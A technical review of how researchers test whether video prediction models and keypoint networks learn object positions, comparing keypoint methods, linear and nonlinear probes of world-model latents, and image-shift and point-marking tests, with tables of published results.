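The comparison with Transporter also shows the effect of receptive field size. Each feature in the original network depends on a patch 24 pixels wide, so a keypoint some distance from an object can still move the features that describe that object. Longa and Henriques' theorem allows a similar offset. Younes and colleagues reduced the patch to 7 pixels and used a finer feature map, which raised the detection score. But the keypoints became less stable and jumped between similar features on different objects.

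The low score for Minderer and colleagues' method may partly reflect the re-implementation, which Younes and colleagues wrote because the original code relied on outdated libraries. The method also seems to vary a lot between training runs. In a later test, Younes and colleagues took the best run of each method and trained a network to predict the keypoints' next positions. With Minderer and colleagues' method, the predicted keypoint was on the right object for 73% of objects, although the average run had detected only 57%. Transporter scored 75% and MINT 84%.

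### Positions inferred from a model of motion

A different approach is to assume a law of motion and let the network infer positions that fit it. Chiappa and Paquet (2019), in *Unsupervised Separation of Dynamics from Pixels*, use a linear state-space model, in which each object has a hidden position p and velocity v that change according to

p_{t+1} = p_t + δ·v_t + c₁ and v_{t+1} = v_t + c₂, plus noise

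Here δ is the time between frames, and c₁ and c₂ represent a constant force such as gravity. A rendering network produces a frame from all the objects' positions, and an inference network estimates the positions from the frames. Training adjusts everything together, including δ and the force.

Chiappa and Paquet used 30-frame videos, 48 by 48 pixels, of one to three white cannonballs on a black background. They plotted the inferred and true paths to compare them. They gave each plot its own scale and chose a training run with little rotation, because the method recovers positions only up to scale and rotation. In effect, they fitted a linear map by eye. They give no number for the position error. The plots support the claim that a linear map can recover positions from the latents, but they don't show that the latents equal positions in pixels.

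As with Gupta and colleagues' velocity penalty, the equations still hold if the positions, velocities and force are all multiplied by the same reversible matrix M, such as a rotation, stretch or shear. The rendering network first multiplies the position by a learned matrix and adds a learned constant, so it can undo both M and a shift and draw exactly the same frame. The model's assumptions about noise may discourage shears, however.

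Unlike that penalty, the law of motion rules out most nonlinear warps, because a warped coordinate would speed up and slow down in ways that fit the equations only as noise.

Knowing the force in pixels would only partly determine M. If gravity is the only force and acts downwards with a known strength, M has to leave that force unchanged, which fixes the vertical scale. A cannonball's horizontal speed is constant, so any horizontal scale still fits. A vertical coordinate with some of the horizontal position mixed in, y + kx, also fits because kx doesn't accelerate.

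One of Chiappa and Paquet's training runs produced the swap shown in the table of matching rules. With two balls crossing the frame, the inference network assigned one set of latents to the ball on the left and the other to the ball on the right, and each set switched to the other ball when the two met in the middle. Paths generated by the learned law of motion still looked very similar to the true ones. A model can therefore generate realistic motion even when the positions it infers from a video follow the wrong objects.

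To make such failures less likely, Chiappa and Paquet started with a law of motion that favoured smooth paths and kept it fixed for the first 10,000 training steps. They then gave agreement with the law a high weight and gradually reduced that weight.

Pixel scores were too close to show which model had explicit positions. When predicting 25 frames from 5, the state-space model with explicit positions had a test loss of 0.691. A standard recurrent network, whose 2,048 latents had no assigned meaning, had a loss of 0.693.

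### When the background moves or objects come and go

Transporter relies on differences between frames, and a moving camera changes almost everything in the image. The Transporter paper lists moving backgrounds as a limitation. *Unsupervised Object Keypoint Learning using Local Spatial Predictability* (Gopalakrishnan, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) showed the consequences in two Atari experiments.

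The PermaKey method trains a network to predict the features in each small patch from the eight patches around it. The prediction tends to fail where an object interrupts its surroundings, and a second network places keypoints to summarise the map of these errors. The method doesn't depend on motion, but its keypoints often lie on the borders of objects instead of at their centres.

In Battlezone, a tank game in which the viewpoint shifts, Transporter's keypoints missed the important parts of the tanks. An agent given these keypoints learned to play no better than a random one, while agents given PermaKey's keypoints averaged over 10,000 points. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues then added coloured strips at random places in other games. Transporter placed many of its keypoints on the strips, while PermaKey placed few there.

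Transporter's 100% score in Pong is therefore evidence about Pong and perhaps about similar scenes. It doesn't guarantee the same result on a new video, and nobody can compute the score there without labels.

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues evaluated keypoints mainly by the game scores of agents that used them, partly because the Transporter team had not released its dataset of true positions. Game scores are a poor substitute for position errors because they also depend on the network that processes the keypoints. Replacing that network, with PermaKey still supplying the keypoints, raised the average score in Frostbite from 311 to 657 but lowered it in Ms. Pac-Man from 1,039 to 906. The researchers themselves call for measures that evaluate keypoints directly.

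Having too many keypoints also causes problems. When PermaKey had more keypoints than necessary in Frostbite, it placed the extra ones in seemingly random locations, such as the image border.

Tracking objects that enter or leave a scene requires keypoints that can switch on and off. Younes and colleagues compared three methods on real videos in which a hand enters, handles an object and leaves. Transporter used the same number of keypoints throughout. Minderer and colleagues' method and MINT both activated more keypoints when the hand appeared, but only MINT switched them off when it left. In videos of a person moving around a cluttered room, all three methods followed the person, but only MINT kept its keypoints on the stationary objects. These datasets had no position annotations, so Younes and colleagues judged the results by eye.

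### Latent particles and current models

Most of these keypoint methods have been superseded as video models, but they still provide much of the direct evidence about learned coordinates. Daniel and Tamar's particle models are still being developed, and in 2026 Daniel and colleagues extended them to real robot videos with the Latent Particle World Model (LPWM).

LPWM divides the frame into patches and uses soft argmax to propose a keypoint in each one. The encoder turns these keypoints into particles. For every visible particle, the decoder draws a small picture and pastes it into the frame at the particle's position. A separate network predicts how the particles will change. It uses a latent action for each particle to represent movements that the past doesn't determine, such as a robot gripper's.

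Pasting ties the position to the image grid, so its scale is fixed, whereas in Chiappa and Paquet's model the scale is arbitrary. The position can still be offset, because an object may not be in the middle of its small picture. If the picture is 32 pixels wide and the object is 10, the object's centre can be up to 11 pixels from the particle along each axis. Moving the particle and decoding the frame wouldn't reveal the offset, since the object would still move by the right amount.

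In the earlier DDLP, a particle could travel across the whole frame, and the model had to track it from one frame to the next. LPWM, the 2026 model, does not track particles. Each particle keeps the identity of its original patch and moves only within a region around it, so the model can encode all the frames in parallel. Because of this limited range, several particles may represent a ball in turn as it crosses the frame.

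That makes the matching rule especially important. Matching the ball to the nearest visible particle in each frame could give a small error, while matching it to one particle for the whole clip could give a very large one. Both results would be correct, but only the second rule tests whether a single latent follows the ball.

LPWM's main comparisons measure picture quality, video quality and success at robot tasks, so they don't show whether its positions are more accurate than those of Transporter or MINT. One baseline has the same number of latents and a similar design, but its latents belong to fixed patches and include no explicit position. On one set of robot videos, LPWM scored 0.070 and this baseline scored 0.113 on LPIPS, a measure of visual difference in which lower is better. On another set, the scores were 0.062 and 0.063, so the baseline produced almost equally good pictures without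 explicit positions.

Daniel and colleagues write that LPWM depends on videos with little camera movement and recurring kinds of scene, such as robot recordings and video games, and that it isn't yet suitable for general video.

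## Probes that read positions out of trained video predictors

Keypoints and particles have image coordinates, so researchers can compare them directly with true positions. LeWorldModel's 192 latents are not coordinates, so to check them researchers have to train a probe on labelled video to predict the recorded positions from them.

### Linear and nonlinear probes

A linear probe estimates one coordinate as a weighted sum of the latents plus a constant:

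x̂ = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₉₂z₁₉₂ + b

Fitting the probe means choosing the weights and the constant that minimise the squared error. Two coordinates need 2 × 193 = 386 fitted numbers. A nonlinear probe is usually a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network that can also undo warps and combine latents in more complicated ways.

Maes and colleagues use linear probes to test whether information is linearly accessible, and nonlinear ones to test whether it is present but possibly entangled with other information. For example, suppose a ball's position x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and a probe receives a single latent:

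| Latent | R² of the best linear probe | R² of the best nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| 3x + 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x³ | 0.84 | 1 |
| x² | 0 | 0 |

The gap for x³ shows that the latent encodes the position nonlinearly. The latent x² gives the ball's distance from the centre but not which side it is on, so no probe can recover the position.

Even if a linear probe and an MLP both score low, the latents may contain information that the probes failed to find. An MLP can imitate any linear probe, so if it scores much lower, the likely cause is its training. In *What Can Latent World Models Know?* (2026), Tan, Xu and colleagues used both kinds of probe to read an object's mass from the latents of models trained on simulated pushing. For one model, the linear probe had an R² of 0.21 and the MLP had 0.00. The MLP missed information that the linear probe had found, although Tan, Xu and colleagues write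 that the MLPs reproduced the linear results.

### LeWorldModel's scores

LeWorldModel trains on video and recorded actions, without position labels. In Push-T, one of its test environments, a blue dot called the agent pushes a T-shaped block across a flat surface. The actions contain some information about how the dot moves. The block moves only when the dot pushes it, so the model has to learn more of the block's motion from the video.

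Maes and colleagues compared LeWorldModel with PLDM and DINO-WM. PLDM is an earlier JEPA with a more complicated loss. DINO-WM predicts the features of DINOv2, a frozen image network pretrained on about 124 million images.

| Position | Model | Squared error, linear | Correlation, linear | Squared error, MLP | Correlation, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | DINO-WM | 1.888 | 0.977 | 0.003 | 0.999 |
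| Agent | PLDM | 0.090 | 0.955 | 0.014 | 0.993 |
| Agent | LeWorldModel | 0.052 | 0.974 | 0.004 | 0.998 |
| Block | DINO-WM | 0.006 | 0.997 | 0.002 | 0.999 |
| Block | PLDM | 0.122 | 0.938 | 0.011 | 0.994 |
| Block | LeWorldModel | 0.029 | 0.986 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

For the block in LeWorldModel, the linear probe reaches a correlation of 0.986 and the MLP reaches 0.999, with a squared error about 29 times smaller. In nearly every row, the squared error is close to 1 − r², as it would be if the positions had been scaled to a variance of 1. On that scale, the linear probe's typical error is √0.029 ≈ 0.17 standard deviations. If the block's positions have a standard deviation of 40 pixels, that is about 7 pixels, compared with about 1.3 for the MLP. The latents therefore contain the block's position almost completely, in a form that is close to linear but not exactly so.

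DINO-WM's linear probe for the agent is the exception. It has the highest correlation of the three models but by far the largest squared error. For positions with a variance of 1, always guessing the average would give a squared error of 1. This probe did worse, with an R² of about −0.89. With the right offset and scale, a probe with its correlation of 0.977 would have a squared error of only 1 − 0.977² ≈ 0.045.

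Either a constant offset of about 1.4 standard deviations or estimates stretched by a factor of 2.4 would explain the difference. The paper gives the squared error as 1.888 ± 0.500. If ± 0.500 is the spread over samples, an offset fits better, because stretched estimates would be nearly right at the centre and badly wrong at the edges, which would make the spread wider.

But a linear probe has a constant term, so a complete fit would have removed any offset from the fitting data. Either the fitting stopped too early or the test data differed from the fitting data. The large error is therefore poor evidence that DINO-WM's latents lack the agent's position, and the MLP recovers that position almost perfectly. For the agent, DINO-WM ranks first among the models by correlation but last by the linear probe's squared error.

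Maes and colleagues also used a simulated robot arm that moves a cube. The correlation for the cube's position was 0.997 with a linear probe and 0.999 with an MLP. For its yaw (how far it has turned around the vertical axis), the correlations were only 0.062 and 0.164. A plain cube looks the same after a quarter turn, so the frame may not show its yaw. The low scores also show that these probes can't fit just any quantity from the 192 latents.

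### When a similar recipe loses the position

Tan and colleagues found that position can be almost unreadable in models trained much like LeWorldModel. In their simulator, a robot finger pushes a single object around a flat arena. The models in the table below receive only video and actions, and they predict latents under the same Gaussian regulariser as LeWorldModel. The researchers varied how far ahead the models predicted and the regulariser's weight, then fitted linear probes on 1,600 episodes and tested them on 800 others. The table shows the R² for the object's position, averaged over three training runs.

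| What the model predicts | Regulariser weight 0.1 | Regulariser weight 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| The next step | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| The next step, three times over | 0.34 | 0.91 |
| 1, 4 and 16 steps ahead | 0.90 | 0.99 |

The model with an R² of 0.05 is the most similar to LeWorldModel, which also predicts one step ahead and uses a weight of 0.1. But Tan and colleagues used a small convolutional encoder and greyscale frames, and each of LeWorldModel's steps covers five simulator steps. Predicting further ahead may be partly why LeWorldModel's latents retained the position.

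The three next-step predictions in the middle row have the same total weight in the loss as predictions at three different distances, so the rise from 0.34 to 0.90 comes from predicting further ahead rather than from giving prediction more weight. The 0.34 had a standard deviation of 0.23 over the three runs, so the same settings can produce quite different latents.

Tan and colleagues explain the effect for velocity, which barely changes the next frame but makes a large difference sixteen steps later. A similar argument may apply to position, which determines whether the finger will hit the object within those sixteen steps.

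Training with a pixel loss didn't guarantee that position could be read out linearly either. In a single run, a video-only model trained to reconstruct pixels had an R² of 0.69 for position. LeWorldModel's high scores are therefore evidence about the networks that Maes and colleagues trained, and a similar model trained on another video needs to be tested separately.

### Objects out of view

Reading the position of a visible object is a fairly weak test of tracking, because the frame already shows where the object is. Reading the position of an object that has left the view is a better test. Suppose a block leaves the camera's view 3 metres along a room, moving at half a metre per step towards a wall at 6 metres. Eight steps later, the block has bounced off the wall and is at 5 metres. The current frame doesn't show it, and a latent that stored only its last visible position would be off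 by 2 metres.

*Flow Equivariant World Models* (Lillemark, Huang and colleagues, 2026) included such objects in its probe test. The model takes video of a simulated room, filmed from the viewpoint of an agent that walks and turns while coloured blocks slide and bounce off the walls. It stores its latents in a map laid out like the room seen from above, and at each step it uses the agent's known action to shift the map. It also keeps several copies of the map that drift at different velocities, so that a moving block's features can move with it. Training compares predicted frames with real ones and never provides the blocks' positions.

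In the test, the model received 70 frames and then predicted another 70 from the agent's actions alone. At each predicted step, probes estimated the positions of all six blocks relative to the agent, including those outside the agent's view. With no new frames, the model had to carry even the visible blocks' positions forward from memory. The probes were correct 96% of the time. Probes of similar size on two diffusion models, which generate video by gradually removing noise, were correct less than 1% of the time.

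The 96% covers visible and hidden blocks together. If half of the estimates were for hidden blocks, at least 92% of those were correct, even if every mistake involved a hidden block. This is much stronger evidence of tracking than LeWorldModel's scores for visible objects. It also contrasts with Xie and Alanwar's result for V-JEPA 2, whose predictor nearly always lost track of the ball inside the box.

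However, each probe had about 7 million parameters. The map might have contained a block's last seen position, its velocity and the time since it was seen, from which the probe computed its current position. The result therefore shows that the information was present, but not that it was linearly readable.

Lillemark and colleagues also checked whether the estimated positions changed correctly from one step to the next. They took the estimated position at one step, added the block's true displacement, and compared the result with the estimate at the next step. The average difference was 6.96 units before training and 0.22 afterwards. A constant offset in the estimates cancels out of this comparison, and a probe that always gave the same answer could also do well if the blocks moved slowly relative to the agent, so the measure is convincing only alongside the 96%.

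### Where motion becomes readable in a large encoder

LeWorldModel has one latent vector per frame, but large video encoders have many layers, each with a vector for every patch of the video. Joseph and colleagues probed every layer of two such encoders, V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2, which learns by filling in masked pixels. They used 392 short clips of a ball rolling in a straight line, in eight directions, at seven speeds and from varied starting points.

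Probes could read the ball's speed from the earliest layers, but its direction only from about a third of the way through the network. In the large version of V-JEPA 2, this change came between layers 7 and 8 of 24. Probes read physical quantities best from the middle layers and less well towards the output, so a probe on the last layer alone could miss information that the network had computed earlier.

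Information about direction also spread across more patches. In the early layers, no single patch had enough information to determine the direction, although a probe on the average of all the patches did moderately well. After the change, many individual patches had enough. When Joseph and colleagues fitted probes on one half of the frame and tested them on the other, the scores rose sharply at the same depth.

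To count the dimensions involved, they fitted a probe, removed the component it used from the latents, and fitted another probe to what remained, repeating this until the probes did no better than chance. Direction took about 40 to 50 rounds at the depth where it first became readable, and up to 80 near the output.

These results concern motion, not position. A ball can roll to the right at the same speed anywhere in the frame, so we can't work out where it is from its direction and speed. A signal for direction that works in every part of the frame may even be independent of position.

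Videos with several objects were also harder. On CLEVRER, the simulated dataset that Younes and colleagues used for keypoints, direction became readable at a similar depth, but the plotted R² for individual objects' velocity, averaged by shape, reached only about 0.2.

Anyone using this method to probe for position has to decide whether to average the patch vectors. Averaging discards each patch's location, so a probe can find the ball's position only if the vectors themselves encode it. A probe that receives all the vectors in order can also infer the position from the locations of the patches that respond to the ball.

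### What a good score has to beat

**Raw pixels.** In a simple video, a linear probe can read the position directly from the frame. Take a ball of n pixels with brightness c on a black background. Multiplying the brightness I of each pixel by its column number u and adding up the results gives

Σ u·I(u,v) = n·c·x

where x is the ball's average column. Dividing by n·c gives the exact position, so raw pixels have an R² of 1. If a second object with the same area and brightness moves independently over the same range, the sum becomes n·c·(x₁ + x₂), and the best estimate of x₁ from it has an R² of only 0.5.

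This matters for Two-Room, another of LeWorldModel's environments, in which a red dot moves between two plain rooms. A linear probe on LeWorldModel's latents predicted the dot's position with a correlation of 0.996, but a probe on raw pixels might do almost as well, and Maes and colleagues don't report that baseline. V-JEPA 2 is better evidence that a network can make position easier to read, because its latents gave a much smaller position error than raw pixels.

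One control is to probe an untrained network, because random weights scramble a frame but often preserve much of its information. Lotter and colleagues included an early version of this control in their PredNet experiment. Maes and colleagues don't report this comparison.

Tan and colleagues found a case where the untrained network did as well as the trained one. They used recordings of real robots and tested linear probes on tasks that were not in the training data. The probes evidently read the position of the robot's end effector, the tip of its arm.

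| Network | Inputs | R² for position |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Camera, arm pose, force | 0.98 |
| Trained to predict latents, pose and force | Camera, arm pose, force | 0.97 |
| Trained to predict latents | Camera only | 0.03 |

The arm's pose was one of the network's inputs, and the first row shows that random weights passed this information through, so the 0.97 is not strong evidence that the network had learned to track the arm. The network that had to find the arm in the camera image failed this test almost completely.

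Training can also make information harder for a probe to read. A probe for the force on the arm had an R² of 0.91 on the untrained network, but −0.16 on the network with the same inputs after training to predict only latents.

A large probe may be able to fit almost any function of the latents. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks to measure this ability in probes of language models, and Tan and colleagues cite that work on the importance of probe size. To test a position probe, a researcher could divide the frame into cells, give each cell a random number, and train the same probe to predict the number of the cell containing the ball. Neighbouring cells would have unrelated numbers, so a linear probe would normally do badly. If a nonlinear probe predicts the random numbers as well as the real coordinates, its score on the coordinates shows only that the latents distinguish positions.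 Neither Maes and colleagues nor Tan and colleagues report such a test.

Using a smaller probe reduces the same problem. A linear probe that reads two coordinates from LeWorldModel has 386 fitted parameters, whereas Lillemark and colleagues' probes have millions.

Holding out whole videos matters because neighbouring frames are often nearly identical. If frame 100 of a video is used to fit the probe and frame 101 to test it, a flexible probe can score well by memorizing positions. Tan and colleagues tested on separate episodes, and Lillemark and colleagues held out 5% of their videos. Joseph and colleagues kept related samples in the same group when splitting their data. Maes and colleagues don't say how they split their data, which is more of a concern for the MLP scores than for the linear ones.

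A simple check is to pair each video with the recorded positions from an unrelated video. The probe should then fail on the test frames. If it succeeds, it has probably memorized neighbouring frames.

**New scenes.** A probe can also rely on features of a familiar setting. In a single training run on a second robot, Tan and colleagues' camera-only network had an R² for position of 0.76 in new episodes of familiar tasks but 0.48 in unfamiliar tasks. Holding out part of the frame, as Longa and Henriques did with their white squares, is another way to test for this.

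This control is especially important when a video has no position labels, because the probe then has to be fitted on a labelled video and still work on the unlabelled one.

Low scores also need a comparison, because the video may not contain the information being probed for. Tan and colleagues therefore trained a separate network to estimate each quantity directly from the observations. For drag, which determines how quickly a sliding object slows down, this network had an R² of 0.99 when the object slid freely but only 0.63 when the finger was touching it, even though the network received the object's true position and velocity. Missing information in the data therefore partly explains a weak readout of drag during contact, as it would for the position of a ball that has been hidden since the video began.

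### Why probes support only the first two claims

A probe that passes these controls is evidence that the latents contain position information. If the probe is linear, it is also evidence that a weighted sum of the latents gives the position.

A linear probe's accuracy doesn't support the claim that a particular latent equals the position in pixels, because the probe's fitted weights and constant compensate for a wrong scale, offset or rotation.

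A probe also does not show that the model uses what the probe reads. Suppose latents 1 and 2 both equal the ball's position, but the predictor uses only latent 1. A probe could read the position from latent 2 alone and still score perfectly.

In Two-Room, the model whose latents allowed a more accurate linear readout of position did worse at planning. The linear probe's correlation for the dot's position was 0.996 for LeWorldModel and 0.824 for DINO-WM. But *Sub-JEPA* (Zhao, Nie and colleagues, 2026) compiled planning results in which DINO-WM reached the goal in 100% of trials and LeWorldModel in 84%.

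Zhao and colleagues blame LeWorldModel's regulariser, which pushes the latents to vary equally in all 192 directions even though the task is very simple. LeWorldModel plans by minimising the squared distance between the predicted latents and those of the goal. If two directions encode the dot's coordinates and all the directions vary equally, those two contribute only 2/192, or about 1%, of the average squared distance between unrelated frames. A linear probe can give the other 190 directions zero weight, but the planner's distance weights all 192 equally. When Zhao and colleagues applied the regulariser to smaller groups of directions instead, the success rate rose to 95%.

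Tan and colleagues found a similar gap between what a probe could read and what a model predicted. Adding training targets let a probe read drag almost perfectly from one model's latents when an object was sliding freely. But the model predicted that objects with more drag would slide further, when they should stop sooner.

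## Tests that change the video and watch the model

Fitting a probe requires recorded positions, which an unlabelled video doesn't have. But a researcher can edit the video to move an object by a known distance without knowing where the object was. For example, moving a ball 8 pixels to the right increases its horizontal coordinate by 8.

### Shifting the whole frame

The simplest edit moves the entire picture:

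1. Compute the latent z for a frame.
2. Shift the frame by t pixels and compute z again.
3. Repeat for many frames and several values of t, both horizontally and vertically.
4. Fit a straight line to the change in z as a function of t.

A keypoint's horizontal coordinate should have a slope of 1 for horizontal shifts and 0 for vertical ones. For horizontal shifts, the slope is 0.5 if the latent is at half scale and −1 if it is mirrored. A constant offset can't be detected by shifting the video, because it appears in both values of z and cancels in their difference.

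A single slope can hide a nonlinear relationship between the latent z and position. For example, the cosine latent that video of a bouncing ball tends to produce changes much less when a shift starts near a wall. Plotting each change in z against its starting value reveals this without position labels. The test also needs several shift sizes, because a single size can miss a periodic distortion.

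The test can also find a position inside an unstructured vector. Let v be the list of slopes, one for each latent. If the latents are a rotation of the true variables, as in Klindt and colleagues' idealised theorem, the combination

x̂ = (v·z)/(v·v)

gives the horizontal position in pixels, up to a constant. Take the earlier example in which one latent is (x + c)/√2 and the other is (x − c)/√2, where c is the ball's brightness. A horizontal shift raises both equally, so v weights them equally and the brightness cancels. If the latents are not a rotation, x̂ can still have a slope of 1 while mixing in some brightness. Changing the ball's brightness and checking that x̂ stays the same would catch this.

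With two balls in the frame, however, v combines the directions for both. In the same idealised case, if the spreads are equal, x̂ is the average of the two balls' positions.

### What a whole-frame shift misses

The more general problem is that a whole-frame shift also moves the background, so a keypoint fixed to a stain on the wall has a slope of 1, just like a keypoint on the ball.

The edit can also leave a blank strip at one edge of the frame, and a network could respond to the width of that strip while ignoring every object. Zhao, Matsuzawa and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Machine Learning Models with NERO*, avoided blank strips by cutting a 128-by-128-pixel window from a larger photograph and moving the window by up to 64 pixels in each direction. They left out photographs in which the window would have crossed the edge. The same method works on a video if the researcher crops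 every frame, but the object has to stay well inside the crop, because convolutional networks can also infer location from the zeros padded around an image. If the crops have to be enlarged to fit the model's input size, the expected slope changes too. For example, enlarging a 64-pixel crop to 80 pixels turns an 8-pixel shift into a 10-pixel one.

For keypoints, the most serious weakness of this test is that an untrained network can pass it. Random convolutional filters produce a map that peaks somewhere, perhaps at the brightest corner, and the peak moves with the picture. If the softmax is sharp enough, soft argmax gives a slope of 1 before any training. Cheng, Su and Maji (2020) make a similar point in *On Equivariant and Invariant Learning of Object Landmark Representations* about a related condition, that a feature should stay the same at the same point of an object when the image deforms.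 Raw pixel values satisfy this condition, and so does a feature that is constant everywhere.

A slope of 1 is therefore better evidence of tracking when it comes from a vision transformer or a whole-frame vector, whose design does not guarantee that slope, than when it comes from a convolutional keypoint network. In either case, the same test should be run on the untrained network as a control.

Passing a test is also weaker evidence if the model was trained on that test. *Pretrained equivariant features improve unsupervised landmark discovery* (Rahaman, Ghosh and Thiery, 2021) describes a common loss that penalises landmarks for not moving with a known deformation of the image. On its own, this loss generally makes all the landmarks coincide, so researchers add a penalty that spreads them out.

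Even with that penalty, the equivariance didn't extend to the layers before the landmarks. Rahaman and colleagues deformed 128-by-128-pixel images of people and looked for the features that best matched seven annotated body points in the originals. In most of the layers they tested, only about 57% of the matches were within 20 pixels of the right place, compared with at most 8% for random guesses. The shift test should therefore use the latent that the claim is about, since a later layer may behave differently.

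### Moving only the object

To avoid the effects of a moving background, a researcher can move one object, such as a ball, and hold everything else fixed. If the camera is stationary, they can copy a patch that contains the ball, cover the original with background from a frame in which the ball is elsewhere, and paste the patch t pixels away. If the model takes several frames at once, they have to shift the ball by the same amount in every frame, because shifting it in only one would also change its apparent velocity.

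The table shows how much several latents would rise after shifts of 8 pixels to the right.

| What the latent measures | Whole frame shifts | Only the ball shifts | Everything except the ball shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ball's centre | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| A point 3 pixels right of the centre | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| The ball's position at half scale | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| A stain on the wall | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| The midpoint between the ball and a box | 8 | 4 | 4 |
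| The ball's position relative to the box | 0 | 8 | −8 |

Moving only the ball raises both the half-scale and midpoint values by 4, so it doesn't distinguish them, but shifting the whole frame does. The ball's centre and the point 3 pixels to its right give the same results in every column.

The network may respond to the seam around a pasted patch or to a shadow left behind. Pasting the patch back in its original place is a useful control, because any change in the latent must then come from the editing.

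On a plain background, the patch can be a rough rectangle around the ball, because the test uses only the displacement. An exact outline would give the ball's centre, which is effectively a position label.

If the latent's slope is 1 for the ball wherever the ball starts, and the latent doesn't change when other objects move or colours change, then it equals the ball's position plus an unknown constant. This supports the claim that position can be read linearly from the latent. It also supports the claim that the latent equals the position in pixels, except for the offset. It doesn't show that the predictor uses the latent.

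### A consensus in place of a label

Zhao, Matsuzawa and colleagues propose a way to measure the errors that remain. They run the model on many shifted copies of an image, undo the shift in each output and average the results. For one coordinate,

consensus = average over t of [z(frame shifted by t) − t]

The consensus then takes the place of the label, and each output's distance from it counts as an error.

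Suppose a ball is at x = 60 and the shifts are −8, 0 and 8 pixels. The table compares three latents.

| Latent | Outputs | After undoing the shifts | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact position | 52, 60, 68 | 60, 60, 60 | 60 |
| 3 pixels too high | 55, 63, 71 | 63, 63, 63 | 63 |
| Half scale, x/2 + 10 | 36, 40, 44 | 44, 40, 36 | 40 |

The disagreement in the last row shows that the scale is wrong. The latent that is 3 pixels too high has a measured error of zero because its estimates all agree. The average is also wrong by 20 pixels in the last row, so a researcher should check the spread before using the average as an estimate of position.

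Averaging over shifts helps with errors that vary with the shift. For example, if a network rounds every position to the nearest multiple of 5 pixels, a ball at 42 gives 40. With shifts of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 pixels, the outputs are 40, 45, 45, 45 and 45. Subtracting the shifts gives 40, 44, 43, 42 and 41, which average 42.

Zhao, Matsuzawa and colleagues measured an object detector's errors against both the consensus and human-drawn boxes. In the image they show, the two gave nearly the same pattern of errors over the range of shifts. But the detector had trained on labelled boxes, which kept its average output close to the truth, and training on video alone doesn't calibrate a latent in that way.

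Their detector also had a fault that resembles a latent switching from one object to another. It proposed three boxes for one image, and shifting the image slightly changed which box it ranked highest. The top-ranked box then fitted the object poorly, though a good box was among the three. Shifting the frame a few pixels at a time can expose this kind of switch, which an average over the whole test set would hide.

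### Marking a point and finding it again

The shift test imposes a movement on the video. A marking test instead asks whether the model follows movements that are already there. The idea comes from counterfactual world modelling, which compares a prediction for a real frame with a prediction for an edited frame that never occurred. Bear, Feigelis and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying (Machine) Vision via Counterfactual World Modeling*, introduced the procedure:

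1. Add a small coloured mark to an object in the first frame.
2. Predict the next frame both with and without the mark.
3. Subtract one prediction from the other.
4. Find the largest difference. If the model has carried the mark along with the object, this is where the marked point has gone.

A weak, spread-out difference suggests that something now hides the point. The test cannot trace a surface that first comes into view in the second frame, because no mark in the first frame can lead to it.

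The predictor also receives a few patches of the real second frame, because without them it often couldn't determine which way things had moved. The test therefore measures whether the model can infer the whole scene's motion from those patches, not whether it can forecast the motion without them. If a patch covers the mark's destination, the model receives the unmarked original there and the mark disappears. Averaging over several random choices of patches reduces this problem.

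*Understanding Physical Dynamics with Counterfactual World Modeling* (2023) divides the change in the model's prediction by the size of the mark added to the first frame, then takes the limit as the mark shrinks to zero. The resulting derivative of the prediction with respect to the first frame gives the movement of every pixel at once.

### How much depends on the mark

Fixed marks, such as a coloured square, often fail because they can stay behind when the object moves or vanish from the prediction (Stojanov, Wendt and colleagues, 2025, *Self-Supervised Learning of Motion Concepts by Optimizing Counterfactuals*). The paper's method, Opt-CWM, trains a small network to design a soft blob of colour for each point. The training signal comes from another predictor, which receives only the first frame and the estimated movements of some points. This predictor can predict the second frame well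 only if those movements are right, so neither network needs position labels.

The method was tested on TAP-Vid, a benchmark in which people have recorded the paths of points in real videos. Its accuracy score is the share of visible points that a tracker places within a set distance of their true position, averaged over distances of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pixels in frames scaled to 256 by 256 pixels. A tracker that was always exactly 3 pixels off would score 60%.

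At matched settings on the DAVIS videos, learned marks scored 58.6%, green squares 47.4% and red squares 36.3%. The predictor was the same each time, so the 11-point gap between green and red squares came from their colour. A low score can therefore result from the choice of mark rather than from the model. At the most basic settings, learned marks scored only slightly higher than green squares (34.3% against 32.7%).

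*Taming generative video models for zero-shot optical flow extraction* (2025) introduces KL-tracing, another way to detect the mark, for models that predict a probability distribution for each patch of the next frame. For each patch, it compares the distributions with the mark (p) and without it (q) using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p·ln(p/q), and selects the patch with the largest value. Suppose the mark raises the probability of red in one patch from 1% to 30%. Most frames sampled from the model would still show no red there, but the divergence would be about 0.78, compared with zero for an unaffected patch.

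When a point could have gone to several places, a model that predicts only one frame has to average over them. *World Modeling with Probabilistic Structure Integration* (2025) gives this as the main reason for using a model that predicts distributions. Some video generators don't suit the method. *Taming generative video models* found that Stable Video Diffusion lacked fine control because it uses a coarse code for the whole scene.

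### A red dot in a video generator

In *Point Prompting*, Shrivastava, Mehta and colleagues (2025) applied a similar test to frozen video diffusion models. They drew a red dot on the first frame, added noise to the rest of the video and let the model regenerate it. They then searched each regenerated frame for red pixels.

The generators tended to remove the dot, since red dots are rare in real videos. To counter this, Shrivastava and colleagues computed the noise estimate twice at every step, once from the marked first frame and once from the original, and exaggerated the difference:

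estimate = (λ + 1)·(estimate with dot) − λ·(estimate without dot)

Here λ sets the strength of the exaggeration. Without this step, accuracy on DAVIS fell from 63.5% to 38.5% at the original resolution. Tracking the point by its original colour, without adding a dot or regenerating the video, scored only 21.1%, so most of the accuracy came from the generator rather than the search for coloured pixels.

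The table compares the methods on two sets of TAP-Vid videos. The red dot's DAVIS score comes from 256-by-256-pixel videos, while Opt-CWM received 512-pixel inputs.

| Method | DAVIS | Kinetics |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual world model, fixed mark | 26.3% | 25.0% |
| Opt-CWM, learned marks | 64.8% | 57.7% |
| Red dot in the generator Wan2.1 | 57.3% | 41.5% |
| Matching DINOv2 image features | 31.2% | 24.2% |
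| TAPNext, a tracker trained with labels | 79.5% | 64.5% |

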